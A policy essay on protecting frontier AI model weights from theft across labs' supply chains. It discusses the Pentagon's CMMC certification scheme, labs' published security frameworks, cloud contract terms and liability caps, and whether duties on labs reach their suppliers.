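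A subcontractor that receives sensitive information needs at least Level 2, regardless of its size or how many companies stand between it and the department. If the main contractor needs an outside assessment, so does a subcontractor that handles the same kind of information. A cloud provider that stores the information for a contractor must meet a separate federal standard for cloud security.

A subcontractor needs a certificate only if it receives the information, so the main contractor has a reason to share less. The same rule for weights would encourage labs to remove logins that contractors don't need. The scheme also works for companies that couldn't pay damages, because they can't get the work without a certificate.

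The US Department of Defense took nearly six years to start putting its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) into contracts. It published the first version in January 2020, announced a simpler one in November 2021, and began adding it to contracts on 10 November 2025. It planned to phase in outside assessments from November 2026 and apply the scheme fully from November 2028. A similar delay in AI security rules would span several generations of models.

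Certification is also expensive. The *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program* rule (2024) estimated that the scheme would cover about 221,000 companies, and that about 77,000 of them would need an outside assessment at Level 2. It put the cost of that assessment and the yearly paperwork at a little over $100,000 per company every three years, which adds up to around $8 billion across those companies. The estimate excludes the cost of the controls themselves, because companies should already have had them.

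A lab's supply chain is much smaller. Assessing fifty contractors at the same price would cost a little over $5 million every three years, which the lab in the running example could easily pay. Level 2 was not designed for a target as valuable as a frontier model, and assessing contractors' defenses against skilled state hackers would cost more.

There is little evidence so far that CMMC reduces theft. In *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2021), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the Defense Department for not working out how to measure the scheme's success. Widespread outside assessment is also too recent to have shown much. The earlier failure does show that passing a duty down to suppliers on paper doesn't ensure that they carry it out.

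### What the labs promise

Labs' own frameworks matter more now that state laws can punish a lab for breaking them. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares five of these frameworks with the EU code. The table lists the security that labs promised in those versions, some of which they have since revised.

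| Lab and date of framework | Security promised for its more dangerous models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protection against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not the most skilled states or sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A set of stronger controls, without a RAND level |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on the dangerous ability |
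| Meta, July 2025 | Restricted access and protection against theft, as far as is feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, August 2025 | Protection against a motivated thief who isn't a state |

The labs' security promises are hard to compare because only Google DeepMind used RAND's scale. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a sample document for labs to adapt, sets SL3 on that scale as the minimum, with stronger security for more dangerous models. If every lab used the same scale, cloud providers would know what to expect from each one.

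Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The median was 21 per cent on the part that includes protection against theft. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall.

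The scores measure what companies have written down, and a lab with a vague framework may still have good security. But a partner or regulator can't hold a lab to a commitment it hasn't made. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. The state laws should help a little, because they require a large developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of an important change.

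Several companies judge their risks relative to those of competitors. Google DeepMind, for example, warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If every lab waits for the others, the result is a coordination failure.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy dealt most directly with partners, requiring the company to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 standard even when they ran in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This made Anthropic responsible for checking its cloud providers, but the policy didn't disclose what those providers had agreed to do.

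### What the contracts contain

The security terms in contracts between frontier labs and their cloud providers are largely secret. Outsiders generally can't tell whether Amazon or Google has promised a particular security level for Claude, whether Anthropic can inspect the data centers, or whether the providers must impose the same terms on their own suppliers.

Flow-down clauses are common for other kinds of data, and they give a chatbot user's personal details a legal protection along the supply chain that the model's weights lack. European privacy law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to impose the same data protection duties on any firm it passes the data to, and the first company remains liable if that firm fails to meet them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish terms of this kind for their customers' data.

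Standard cloud contracts also limit what a provider owes after a breach. Amazon's public terms generally cap its liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A large lab would negotiate its own terms, but if a cap like Amazon's applied to Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month contract with SpaceX, SpaceX could owe up to $15 billion. The cap would be much lower for a small contractor because its fees are smaller.

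### Can developers bind their suppliers?

A law that binds only the lab does little to prevent theft if the lab's partners don't improve their own security. In the running example, if the lab had to provide 5.88 units of security while the contractor stayed at 0.69, thieves would still succeed half the time and the lab would waste $52 million.

The lab chooses its suppliers and can make security a condition of their contracts. It also knows what each one can access, which a regulator would struggle to find out. If the law required the lab to bring every company with access up to 5.88 units of security and pay for all of it, the lab would spend $100 million. It could still expect to end up with $897 million, compared with $493 million if everyone stayed at the contractor's level. So a duty on the lab alone could produce the right result if it covered every copy of the weights and every login.

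The state laws don't clearly create that duty. They require a lab to describe how it protects its weights, but they neither limit the description to the lab's own machines nor require it to cover its suppliers' machines. A lab left to choose its suppliers' security standard would also base it on its own losses. In the example, a lab that pays for everyone's security stops at 4.07 units because it doesn't count the harm to the public. The EU code comes closer to creating the duty, because its register must include every copy of the weights and its security minimum applies wherever they are.

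Labs also have much less power over cloud providers than over small contractors. Only a few cloud companies hold frontier weights, so regulating them directly would add few inspections and spare each lab a separate negotiation.

Contracts become less reliable further down the chain. Notion, for example, could have required good security from Fireworks. But it would have needed a flow-down clause to extend that requirement to the cloud provider where Fireworks' second breach began, and some way to check that the provider complied.

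Such clauses largely do not cover open-source software. A lab that downloads a free package usually has no contract with its maintainers, and the licence typically disclaims responsibility for faults.
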